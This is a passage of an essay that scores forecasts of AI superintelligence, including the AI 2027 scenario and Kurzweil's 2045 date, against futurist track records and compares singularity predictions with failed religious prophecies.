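The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check than Kurzweil's books. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and it includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. Its authors have graded it several times. They are judging their own work, as Kurzweil did, but unlike him they have reported many misses.

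AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on these figures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%.

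As with Kurzweil, the overall score depends on how we count. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, so that computing wouldn't dominate the result, and this lowered their own score.

They also had to decide which prediction to grade. Progress in the length of coding task AI can complete was 104% as fast as in one of their central model runs, but only 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error. The graph is the fairer standard because it is what readers saw in April 2025.

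A forecast's score also depends on when it is checked. OpenAI's valuation had been rising at 44% of the predicted pace, but one of the graders later said, in an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, that it was back on trend. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, found the scenario only about a month behind, though its author acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

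By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the authors had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. They found some clear misses in the scenario's account of 2026. China had not merged its leading AI projects, and the authors doubted that American companies had reached the predicted level of security. But the scenario correctly placed the best Chinese models about half a year behind the American ones.

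In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This is impressive if METR's rough estimates are right. But Naam concluded from OpenAI's data on real tasks that reality was falling further behind the scenario.

The scenario's most important claim, a rapid takeoff to superintelligence during 2027, cannot be scored yet. The scenario described the first year or so of AI development after its publication quite well, except that it predicted faster progress than occurred. That should give us some confidence in its account of current trends, but it is weak evidence about what happens after AI systems take over AI research.

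### Sceptics who gave dates

We should score sceptics by the same rules. A sceptic who predicted every January that the singularity wouldn't happen that year would have been right every time so far without showing any skill, so predictions about particular abilities are a better test.

The best early example is the Scottish chess master David Levy's 1968 bet with several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet had a deadline and a result that nobody could dispute, and Levy won it in 1978. Most respondents to a survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s were also right in thinking that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database counts that survey as a single prediction, so it probably makes early AI researchers look more optimistic than they were. More recently, Marcus was right to doubt Musk's guess that AI would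 be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.

Sceptics have done worse on narrower tasks. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky did, gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which gives Christiano a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky, if we take 16% as his forecast, a better but still poor 0.71.

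People who expected fast progress have also been too cautious lately. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee abandoned a forecast for the end of 2026 as early as February. The forecast was that agents would still fail about half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate implies about 1.7, but it is uncertain enough that he could still be right.

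Even a careful forecast can be hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews its author's prediction about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By the middle of the year, AI agents had found verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough for a paper. The author called the result ambiguous but thought AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit". The author's forecasts about video and logistics were roughly on track.

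These examples are too few to show whether sceptics or believers forecast better, and anyone could choose others to favour one side. A larger record from one person would help. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050. He published the first of his yearly grades for them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

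Marcus has also made a forecast that will be easy to check, provided he and his opponents agree on what AGI means. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He treated it as a victory that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, had moved to a later date. But a forecaster's change of mind doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, and in November 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date earlier.

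## Comparing it with other long-range forecasts

Most people who predict a singularity have made few other predictions whose deadlines have passed, so their track records are little help in judging this one. Forecasters usually look instead at how often similar predictions by other people came true. They call such a group of past predictions a reference class, and they use its success rate as a starting point for judging a new prediction. But every prediction fits several reference classes, and their success rates can be very different.

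### How the choice of class decides the answer

Before we consider any arguments for Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of a singularity in 2045, we could give it a 0% or an 80% chance of being right, depending on which earlier forecasts we compare it with. Among the dated predictions of human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's database, none whose date had passed had come true. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of long-range forecasts in 1967, and Albright (2002) reported that about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct.

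Both figures are misleading. A class made up of earlier predictions of the same event can't contain a success until the event happens. In 1902, everyone who had given an earlier date for the first powered aeroplane flight was wrong, and the Wright brothers flew the next year. The zero means that people have predicted AI too early, not that it won't arrive. The 80% comes from the fields that did best when Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and choosing a class because it did best determines the answer in advance.

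It is better to ask what made past forecasts succeed or fail, and then compare the new forecast with past ones that share those features. Relevant features include how far ahead the forecast looks, whether it extends an existing trend or needs a new invention, and whether it depends on what people will want. We should also choose the comparison group before we know its success rate. If several groups still seem reasonable, we should report the range of their success rates.

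Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about the history of technology, not about AI itself. Two engineers could agree on everything today's systems can do and still expect different futures because one compares AI to electricity, which changed daily life, and the other compares it to flying cars, which never came into wide use.

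### The main studies

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examined the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century, using grades that Albright had collected from a panel of eight experts. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, whose co-head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, later paid the firm Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for being right.

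Dan Luu also tried to avoid choosing futurists by their success, so he took them from a list on Wikipedia. The largest study is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned. Mullins's team checked forecasts about technology, population, the economy and natural resources from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations.

| Forecasts | Number judged | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Correct |
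|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener | 100 | 33 | Eight experts' average grade was "okay" or better | about 45% |
| Asimov | 66 | 30 or more | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 44% |
| Clarke | 325 | 30 or more | Same | 47% |
| Heinlein | 67 | 30 or more | Same | 32% |
| Kurzweil, scored by Luu | 59 | various | Right as written, read strictly | 7% |
| 16 official and expert reports | 435 | 10 or more | Event came within 30% of the forecast interval | 35% |

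Luu gave two other futurists scores similar to Kurzweil's, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. He found several others too vague to score.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts doesn't fit in the table because he asked for probabilities. He asked experts and non-experts to make forecasts for about 60 countries, looking 1 to 25 years ahead. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, so he knew how well random guessing would do. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, also by Muehlhauser, reviews the results that Tetlock published in 2005.

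The experts Tetlock studied were only slightly less accurate on longer-range questions, although people often quote his remark that expert accuracy "declined toward chance" by five years out as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. On the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 on longer ones. Their forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes on the short questions and 13% on the long ones. But the experts weren't accurate even on the short questions, and on the long ones non-experts' forecasts explained as much of the variation and were slightly better calibrated.

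Most of the "long-term" questions Tetlock could score by 2005 looked only three to five years ahead, because few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock and co-authors published more evidence on the longer horizons in 2023. Some of the longer-range questions concern things that change slowly, such as whether a state will deploy a nuclear weapon within 25 years. A forecaster can get most of these right by always predicting no change, so a high success rate may not show skill.

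### Why the hit rates disagree

Strict judging explains part of the gap between Luu and the others. Luu counted near misses as wrong, whereas Karnofsky's percentages leave out both near misses and ambiguous cases. Counting both as wrong lowers Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Luu also objected that Arb had given Asimov and the others credit for saying only that something "may well" happen. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a list of predictions from 2004, but said a judge who gave credit for being roughly right would have given him 7 or 8.

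Even so, stricter grading can't explain the whole gap between 40% and 7%. The futurists Luu reviewed made bolder predictions with shorter deadlines, and he thought Kurzweil's four clear successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that there would be no giant economic collapse.

Luu also criticized Karnofsky for relying on the volunteers' grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. The volunteers skipped statements as they pleased, so adding up all their grades doesn't show what share of the predictions came true. When Luu looked at the average grade for each statement, only 3 of the 105 counted as clearly true. This is a fair correction, but only 32 counted as clearly false on the same averages. The other 70 fell in between, and reporting a single percentage means counting each of them as either true or false.

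Judges can disagree about whether a vaguely worded forecast came true. A 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify if it could only do well on IQ tests, or only play chess. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts they had thought specific enough to check.

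Difficulty is the hardest thing to allow for when comparing forecasts. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with overall accuracy of 76% and 37%, but says he can't interpret the numbers without a feel for the questions. Arb tried to rate difficulty on a scale from 1 ("already generally known") to 5 ("prescient, no trend to go off"). Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right. Surprisingly, Asimov got 48% of his right and Clarke 58%, and both did worse on their other predictions. This may be because the scorers knew the outcomes and were more likely to call a prediction "prescient" if it had come true.

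Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' records looked "fine" and that people should take forecasts of transformative AI (AI that would profoundly change society) more seriously. He argued that today's forecasters put in far more work and state probabilities. Luu replied that a probability is only as good as the guesses behind it. In one elaborate model, the chance of transformative AI ran from 34% to 88% depending mainly on how much cheaper computing would get, and the model's author had no special knowledge of chips. Luu is right about that model, but Karnofsky only needs to show that long-range forecasts are right often enough to be worth reading, and a hit rate of a third would support that.

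Stating probabilities would at least have made Kahn and Wiener's errors measurable. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the claims that their 100 innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but thinks they expected at least 90 to come true. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance and 45 had come true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving each a 50% chance.

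### What the better forecasters did

In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, and forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. She estimates that random guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time. Her test didn't find any method to be significantly worse than guessing, and she concludes from this that every method beats guessing. But failing to show that experts are worse than chance is no evidence that they are better.

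The comparison between trend-based and expert forecasts is also weaker than it looks. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from the 1964 RAND study, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the method or that one group of people and the odd things they chose to predict. Muehlhauser, who picked the documents for Mullins, advises against drawing any major conclusion from her study.

Albright's results point the same way, though. Kahn and Wiener did well on computers and communication because the trends were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades, with machines becoming cheaper and more capable. The panel gave some of its best grades to "pervasive business use of computers" and direct satellite broadcasts, and some of its worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

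The futurists Luu scored also extended trends, but he found that they rarely examined the causes. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. The actual figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 years in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Futurists writing around 2000 assumed that chips would keep getting faster at the old pace, although engineering students were already learning why they might not.

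The people Luu rated highly knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes. His best examples are memos from Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, which described how the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system. He picked these people because he remembered them being right, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts succeed. Steve Ballmer, who later ran Microsoft, had equally good information but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

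Tetlock reached a similar conclusion by studying a very different group of people. Forecasters who drew on many kinds of evidence did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. In his later forecasting tournaments, ordinary participants did about as well as chance on questions a year away, but the top performers did much better.

### Feasibility, timing and social effects

Like many summaries of this history, *Futurism's Track Record* reports that futurists have been fairly good at saying which technologies are possible but too optimistic about when they will arrive. They have been poor at predicting the long-term effects on society and which products people will buy. The paper describes these as impressions, not the result of a survey. We can roughly check them against the studies.

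If we leave out 12 extreme cases, 236 of the 423 events in Mullins's sample (56%) had happened by the time she checked, but only 152 (36%) had happened on time. Any set of forecasts would show such a gap between feasibility and timing, because an event can't happen on time without happening. Of the events that did happen, 64% were on time, which is respectable, although the allowed window is wide. The window also widens with distance, so a forecast made 30 years ahead can be off by nine years and still count as on time, while one made ten years ahead can be off by only three. This widening is probably why the success rate hardly changed with distance, at 34% for ten years and about 37% for more than twenty.

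Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to be too late as too early, as did Fye and colleagues (2013) in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. But Mullins could measure the error only for events that had happened, so the finding does not rule out a bias toward optimism. The comparison left out the other 187 forecasts, including every forecast of a technology that was expected by 2000 and still hasn't arrived.

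Some of the events that came "early" weren't early either. One forecast from 1975 was that NASA would have certain antennas at three sites in 1985. NASA already had them, so Mullins's team marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. Another, from 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the team marked this forecast wrong too because the figure had passed 55% in 1985, slightly too soon for their rule.

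There is better evidence that social effects are harder to predict. Arb marked which of the three writers' predictions were purely about what technology could do and which were about its effects on the economy or culture. Together, the writers got 51% of the pure technology predictions right and 35% of the others, and each of them did better on technology. Dixon's telephone forecast shows how this happens. He correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead.

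In Mullins's sample, forecasts about population did best, with 41% correct, compared with 37% for technology and 19% for the economy, which did worst. Population totals usually change slowly because most people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, although von Foerster's curve shows that population can also depart from its trend. Social forecasts seem to fail mainly when they depend on choices that people haven't yet had to make.

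### Which parts of the singularity have a precedent

The singularity prediction combines several claims, and we can look for a separate class of forecasts to compare with each. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom named two conditions for technology to radically transform humanity: present trends have to continue, and superintelligence has to be possible.

Forecasts that computing would continue to improve have one of the best records in any of these studies, though much of that record comes from decades in which the trend held. Predictions about what technology will be able to do also have a fair record. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein got about half of theirs right. Educated people, by contrast, have usually erred by underestimating what would become possible. In 1955, few intellectuals apart from people like Turing, von Neumann and Good thought that a machine could match human intelligence,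 and the share who think so has risen since.

Predicted dates have a weaker record. Under Mullins's rule, Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 would count as correct if the singularity came between 2033 and 2057. Suppose we use the science-fiction writers' figure of 50% for the chance that a singularity is feasible, and Mullins's figure of 64% for the chance that it falls within that window if it is feasible. Multiplying the two gives a 32% chance that the prediction is correct. This is only a rough starting point, because the two figures come from different kinds of forecast and neither kind includes anything as large as a singularity.

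The 32% also leaves out the intelligence explosion, which has no good reference class. We have no collection of past technologies that took over their own research, so we can't count how often the process sped up or stalled. The two earlier jumps in economic growth that Hanson identified are too few to give a rate, and nobody forecast them. Most of the long-range successes in these studies came from people who expected a trend to continue, whereas the explosion requires the trend to bend sharply upward. If someone gives that step an even chance, the 32% falls to 16%. Anyone who thinks it nearly certain has to base that confidence on the feedback argument and the measurements of AI research rather than on the history of forecasting.

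For predictions about the next year or two, those measurements should count for much more than any average of past futurists' accuracy, because METR's researchers could examine existing systems, while Kahn and Wiener had to guess at machines thirty years away.

Predictions about life after the singularity, whether of abundance or ruin, belong with forecasts of social effects. The three writers got only about a third of those forecasts right, though some of the correct ones looked thirty or more years ahead. None of the forecasts had to account for a superhuman mind. Vinge was right that people foresee little of how a new technology will change their lives, but past forecasts give no evidence of a horizon beyond which people foresee nothing. If superhuman AI created such a horizon, it would be the first, and we can't use a reference class to determine whether it will.

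## Comparing it with religious predictions of the end of the world

Many critics compare the singularity with religious prophecy rather than with other technology forecasts. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He repeated the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod's joke that it is "the rapture for nerds", now usually quoted as "the rapture of the nerds". In the Rapture, which many American evangelicals expect, Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. If the comparison is right, it counts against the singularity, because every predicted date for the end of the world that has passed was wrong.

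### The case for calling it a religious idea

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), James Hughes finds this expectation in Christianity, Islam and Buddhism, and in some secular movements. Classical Marxists, for example, expected capitalism to impoverish workers everywhere until a revolution brought a workers' paradise.

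Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and new, purified bodies to live in it. He finds all three in popular books about robotics and AI. Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, traces the idea of a radical break in history from ancient Judaism through Christianity to American Protestantism, and argues that it persists among Americans who have left their churches. He suggests that people who no longer trust gods to provide immortality may look to engineers for it. He admits nobody can prove the theory of religion behind this suggestion, and he takes no position on whether the engineers' promises will come true.

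Geraci's account gives critics a better argument than "it sounds religious". If he is right, American culture would have produced predictions like Kurzweil's whether or not the evidence supported them. Widespread, sincere belief in a coming singularity would then be little evidence that it is coming.

### How close the resemblance is

Both kinds of prediction usually describe a sudden break in the near future. Altman's is an exception, since he says we have already passed the event horizon and expects a smooth curve from here. Even this has a religious parallel in the amillennialists Hughes describes, who believe that the promised age has already begun although bad things still happen. Their belief is about as hard to test as Altman's.

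The escape from the body and death is the closest match to religious predictions. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to move their minds into machines, and Geraci says such writers also expect to resurrect the dead through computer simulation. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the same dream of technology freeing the mind from an imperfect and mortal body. But only some versions of the singularity include this. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't involve immortality, and neither does a forecast of 30% economic growth.

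Both kinds of prediction also tend to set apart a group of people who know what is coming. Kurzweil uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. In some singularity predictions, people who adopt the new technology early live long enough to become superhuman, and the rest are left behind. Moravec is harsher, writing that anything that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten".

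The last similarity is that people keep postponing the predicted date. AI researchers have often said that human-level AI was about twenty years away, and several of their dates have passed. However, Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 since 2005. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and their data did not support it.

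### The Millerites in 1844

William Miller, a farmer from New York State who studied the Bible in his spare time, predicted that Christ would return in about 1843. He interpreted the 2,300 days in a passage of the Book of Daniel as years and counted forward from 457 BC. When the period he had announced ended in the spring of 1844, his followers settled on 22 October of that year. Christ didn't return then either, and the day became known as the Great Disappointment.

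Many followers gave up. Others decided that the date had been right but that they had misunderstood the event, which had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this group and, as Hughes notes, still flourish. Someone who announces in 2045 that the singularity has arrived in a form nobody can detect would be doing much the same. Fixing a resolution criterion in advance would rule this out.

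Miller's calculation was exact, and anyone could repeat it. But the only reason to think that anything would happen after 2,300 years was the authority of the text. So a forecast needs more than precise numbers to distinguish it from a prophecy.

### Festinger's flying-saucer group

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter secretly joined her group, along with paid observers. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts.

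Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which is about how people deal with the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events. Many people have since cited the book as evidence that a failed prediction can make believers more committed.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* says that no publication printed an announcement sent out by Martin's follower Charles Laughead, but Kelly found it in a magazine from September 1954. The researchers also judged similar behaviour differently depending on when it happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots, which the book counts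 as part of a period with little recruiting. When Martin spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, the book treats it as energetic recruiting.

After the date passed, the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends or describes the prophecy.

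The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to observe. Its members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prediction failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote the message that the world had been saved. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group, so we can't know whether the group would have produced that message without them.

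The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly replies in the paper that only continued belief in this particular prophecy would support the book. Both points can be true, since people can give up a predicted date but keep the worldview behind it. The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on many other studies. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* quotes a defence that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a failure, or that the effect would last.

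Other groups have mostly not behaved as the book would suggest. In *When the Bombs Drop*, Balch and colleagues describe a Christian sect that didn't try to win converts after its prediction failed. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that the most common outcome is that the group ends, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups do better if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one leader's revelations.

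These cases give us little reason to expect that people who believe in the singularity will become more committed if 2045 passes without it. People kept believing in it after Good's and Vinge's dates failed. They may have done so because computers kept improving, which outsiders could see too, or because few people had built their lives around either date. Their continued belief is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea.

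### Why a resemblance doesn't make a prediction false

In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some Christians took this as a sign of the End Times, and other people bought guns and generators. Hughes uses the case to show that apocalyptic fears can lead to useful action. The fault was real, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new systems. Nothing much happened on 1 January 2000. Many analysts credit the repairs, although people still argue about how much of the spending was necessary. People had to examine the code to learn whether the software would fail, because the religious excitement was not evidence either way.

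A resemblance to religion is evidence against a prediction only if false predictions sound religious more often than true ones. Suppose that 90% of false predictions of a total transformation have the features above, and 60% of true ones do. Finding those features in a prediction then divides the odds that it is right by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). A rough calculation in the last section gave Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 a 16% chance of being right, or odds of 16 to 84. Dividing those odds by 1.5 lowers the chance to about 11%.

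The effect is small because a true prediction of superhuman AI would have several of the same features. If such a system were about to arrive and could cure most diseases, an accurate forecast would have to describe a break in history and much longer lives.

The argument from wishful thinking has a similar limit. If people believe in the singularity because they want to live forever, we should give their confidence no weight, but anyone can still check the evidence they cite, such as the proof of Ord's theorem or the falling price of computing.

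### What the failed dates tell us

Thelot discusses fears of an AI catastrophe alongside a list of dates on which people expected the apocalypse. Suppose such a list has 200 dates, all of which passed uneventfully. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one success and one failure to the record. This gives the next date a 1 in 202 chance of being correct, or about 0.5%.

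That figure is a rough guide. Many of the predictions came from the same few texts, so they aren't 200 separate tests. Also, if one had come true and everyone had died, nobody would have been left to record it. But it is reasonable to give a dated prediction based only on its author's conviction a 1% chance or less.

A testable mechanism is a reason to use a different reference class. Miller's 2,300 years didn't measure anything that could cause Christ to return. Chip supply and the amount of research labour do affect AI progress, so a forecast based on them belongs with other technology forecasts, which have a fair record at best. Von Foerster and colleagues had a mechanism and good data, but their doomsday date passed in November 2026.

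Once we have chosen a reference class, measurements can change the probability further. The size of the change depends on how much more likely those measurements would be if the prediction were true than if it were false.

| Starting probability | Measurements 3 times as likely if true | 10 times as likely | 30 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, from failed end dates | 1.5% | 5% | 13% |
| 16%, from technology forecasts | 36% | 66% | 85% |

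METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed probably belongs near the left of this table. We would almost certainly see a speed-up before an intelligence explosion, but a speed-up might also soon level off. If the chance of seeing a speed-up without an explosion is one in three, the factor is 3. A reader who starts from failed end dates then reaches 1.5%, and one who starts from technology forecasts reaches 36%. They disagree mostly about the reference class, so they would do better to argue about whether the mechanism works than about whether Kurzweil sounds religious.

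### How believers reply

Kurzweil doesn't seem offended by the comparison. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of him holding a street prophet's sign. He replies that his dates come from data on computing, and that his critics expect progress to be linear when it is exponential. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity would be a secular, non-mystical event. Hughes reports that most believers angrily reject the comparison, but that a few welcome it. The futurist John Smart, for example, has compared his idea of a worldwide human-computer mind to the "Omega Point", at which the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected humanity to unite with God.

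Kurzweil's reply works for his claims about hardware, which anyone can compare with the prices and speeds of real machines. It works less well for his claim that people will move their minds into computers, because nobody has done this and so there is no trend to extend.

Another reply is that many people who expect an intelligence explosion dread it, and a wish for immortality can't easily explain why someone expects AI to kill them. Yudkowsky co-founded a research institute in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner, but within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for people to give up the most dangerous new technologies. Hughes points out that Joy and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, and disagreed only about the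 outcome.

Hughes counts such fears as millennial too. He warns of four biases: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, the belief that nothing people do will matter, and the belief that one person or group has a special role in saving the world. Nearly everyone who thinks about the future leans toward at least one, so we learn little about a forecast by finding one in the forecaster. The list is more useful for finding particular mistakes. Kurzweil, for example, argues that technological progress has continued unhindered through wars and depressions, which makes human choices seem unimportant. Historians of technology reply that he leaves out the trends that stalled.

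Critics can accept that believers have some good arguments and still object to their religious habits. Hughes says that talk of catastrophe is not all "merely millennialist fantasies", and in the abstract of his chapter, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he proposes separating well-grounded risks from their "psycho-cultural baggage". If a researcher has a sound model of AI progress but treats anyone who doubts it as unenlightened, we should still judge the model on its merits.

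### Checking how a forecaster changes a date

A prophet and a forecaster may both announce a new date when the old prediction fails. We can check whether the date moved because of new evidence or only because time had passed. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2006, 2016 and 2026 has moved the predicted date from 2026 to 2046 without giving any reason.

A forecaster can honestly keep moving the predicted date back. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is always an even chance that it will take more than about another 13.5 years, so the median arrival date moves back a year for every year that passes without it. But a forecaster who reasons this way can't also claim that progress is speeding up, because that should make the yearly chance rise.

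A forecaster should also be able to name something that could happen, or fail to happen, in the next year or two that would make her less confident that the singularity is coming. If she treats fast progress as proof that it is close and slow progress as a pause before it, her belief doesn't depend on the evidence.

Finally, a forecaster's revisions should average out to zero, because if she expects to lower her probability for 2040 next month, she should lower it now. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests a bias. The forecaster who gives AI a 5% chance of arriving each year passes this test. At the end of 2026, she gives it a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived a year later, she lowers this to 49%, but the 5% chance that it arrives and her probability rises to 100% balances this small fall.

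Changing a forecast too much is also a bad sign. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all her changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). If she starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Ten changes of 20 percentage points already add up to 0.4, so someone who makes them is probably overreacting to the news.

Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both later and earlier. His *AI 2027* scenario described superintelligence by the end of 2027, but he later pushed the date back. In November, Mother Jones quoted him as writing that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen "in 2027 after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that his group had moved its forecast five months earlier and cited METR's report as its most important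 new evidence.

The passing of time alone can't move a date earlier, so Kokotajlo passes the first check as well as the third. He does fairly well on the second, because his group publishes its misses and a quiet 2027 would clearly count against him. But in his November statement he gave no probability and didn't specify what would count as an intelligence explosion. The Millerites also had a reason for their second date, but they reached that date by reinterpreting the same scriptures, whereas Kokotajlo had new measurements. He may still have given them too much weight, since METR's figures are rough and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

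Kurzweil's dates are harder to judge this way. He has kept them for more than twenty years, so they don't show what evidence would change his mind.

### The comparison in November 2026

The Business Times used the language of prophecy that month, with "the end might be nigh" in its headline and "doomsayers" and "Cassandras" in the text. In Greek myth, Cassandra was right and nobody believed her. The article allowed that the people giving the warnings might be badly mistaken, exaggerating to get attention or funding, or right. It didn't argue that they were wrong because they sounded like prophets.

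It also noted that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when they began trading on 19 November, although the company's founders have warned that AI could end humanity. This doesn't show that investors think the warnings are false. Someone who believes them might still buy the shares, because they may get rich if the warnings turn out to be false and will be no worse off for having bought them if AI kills everyone.

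Mother Jones came closer to describing a group that knows, reporting that a small circle of nonprofits has come to dominate AI safety and that two of the alarmed experts it quoted, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. When people in a small group read the same reports and talk to one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. This is true of any small field, including those whose warnings turned out to be right.

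The sceptics in the article argued mostly from evidence. One said METR's report was missing too much, and others pointed to the smaller speed-up at OpenAI and the possibility that money and computing power will stop growing so fast. These objections are stronger than the comparison with religion because new data could settle them.

Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this kind of fear an outlier even among people who worry about AI. By May 2027 we will know whether either has happened, but he didn't say how likely "reasonable" is, so if neither has, that won't show he was wrong.

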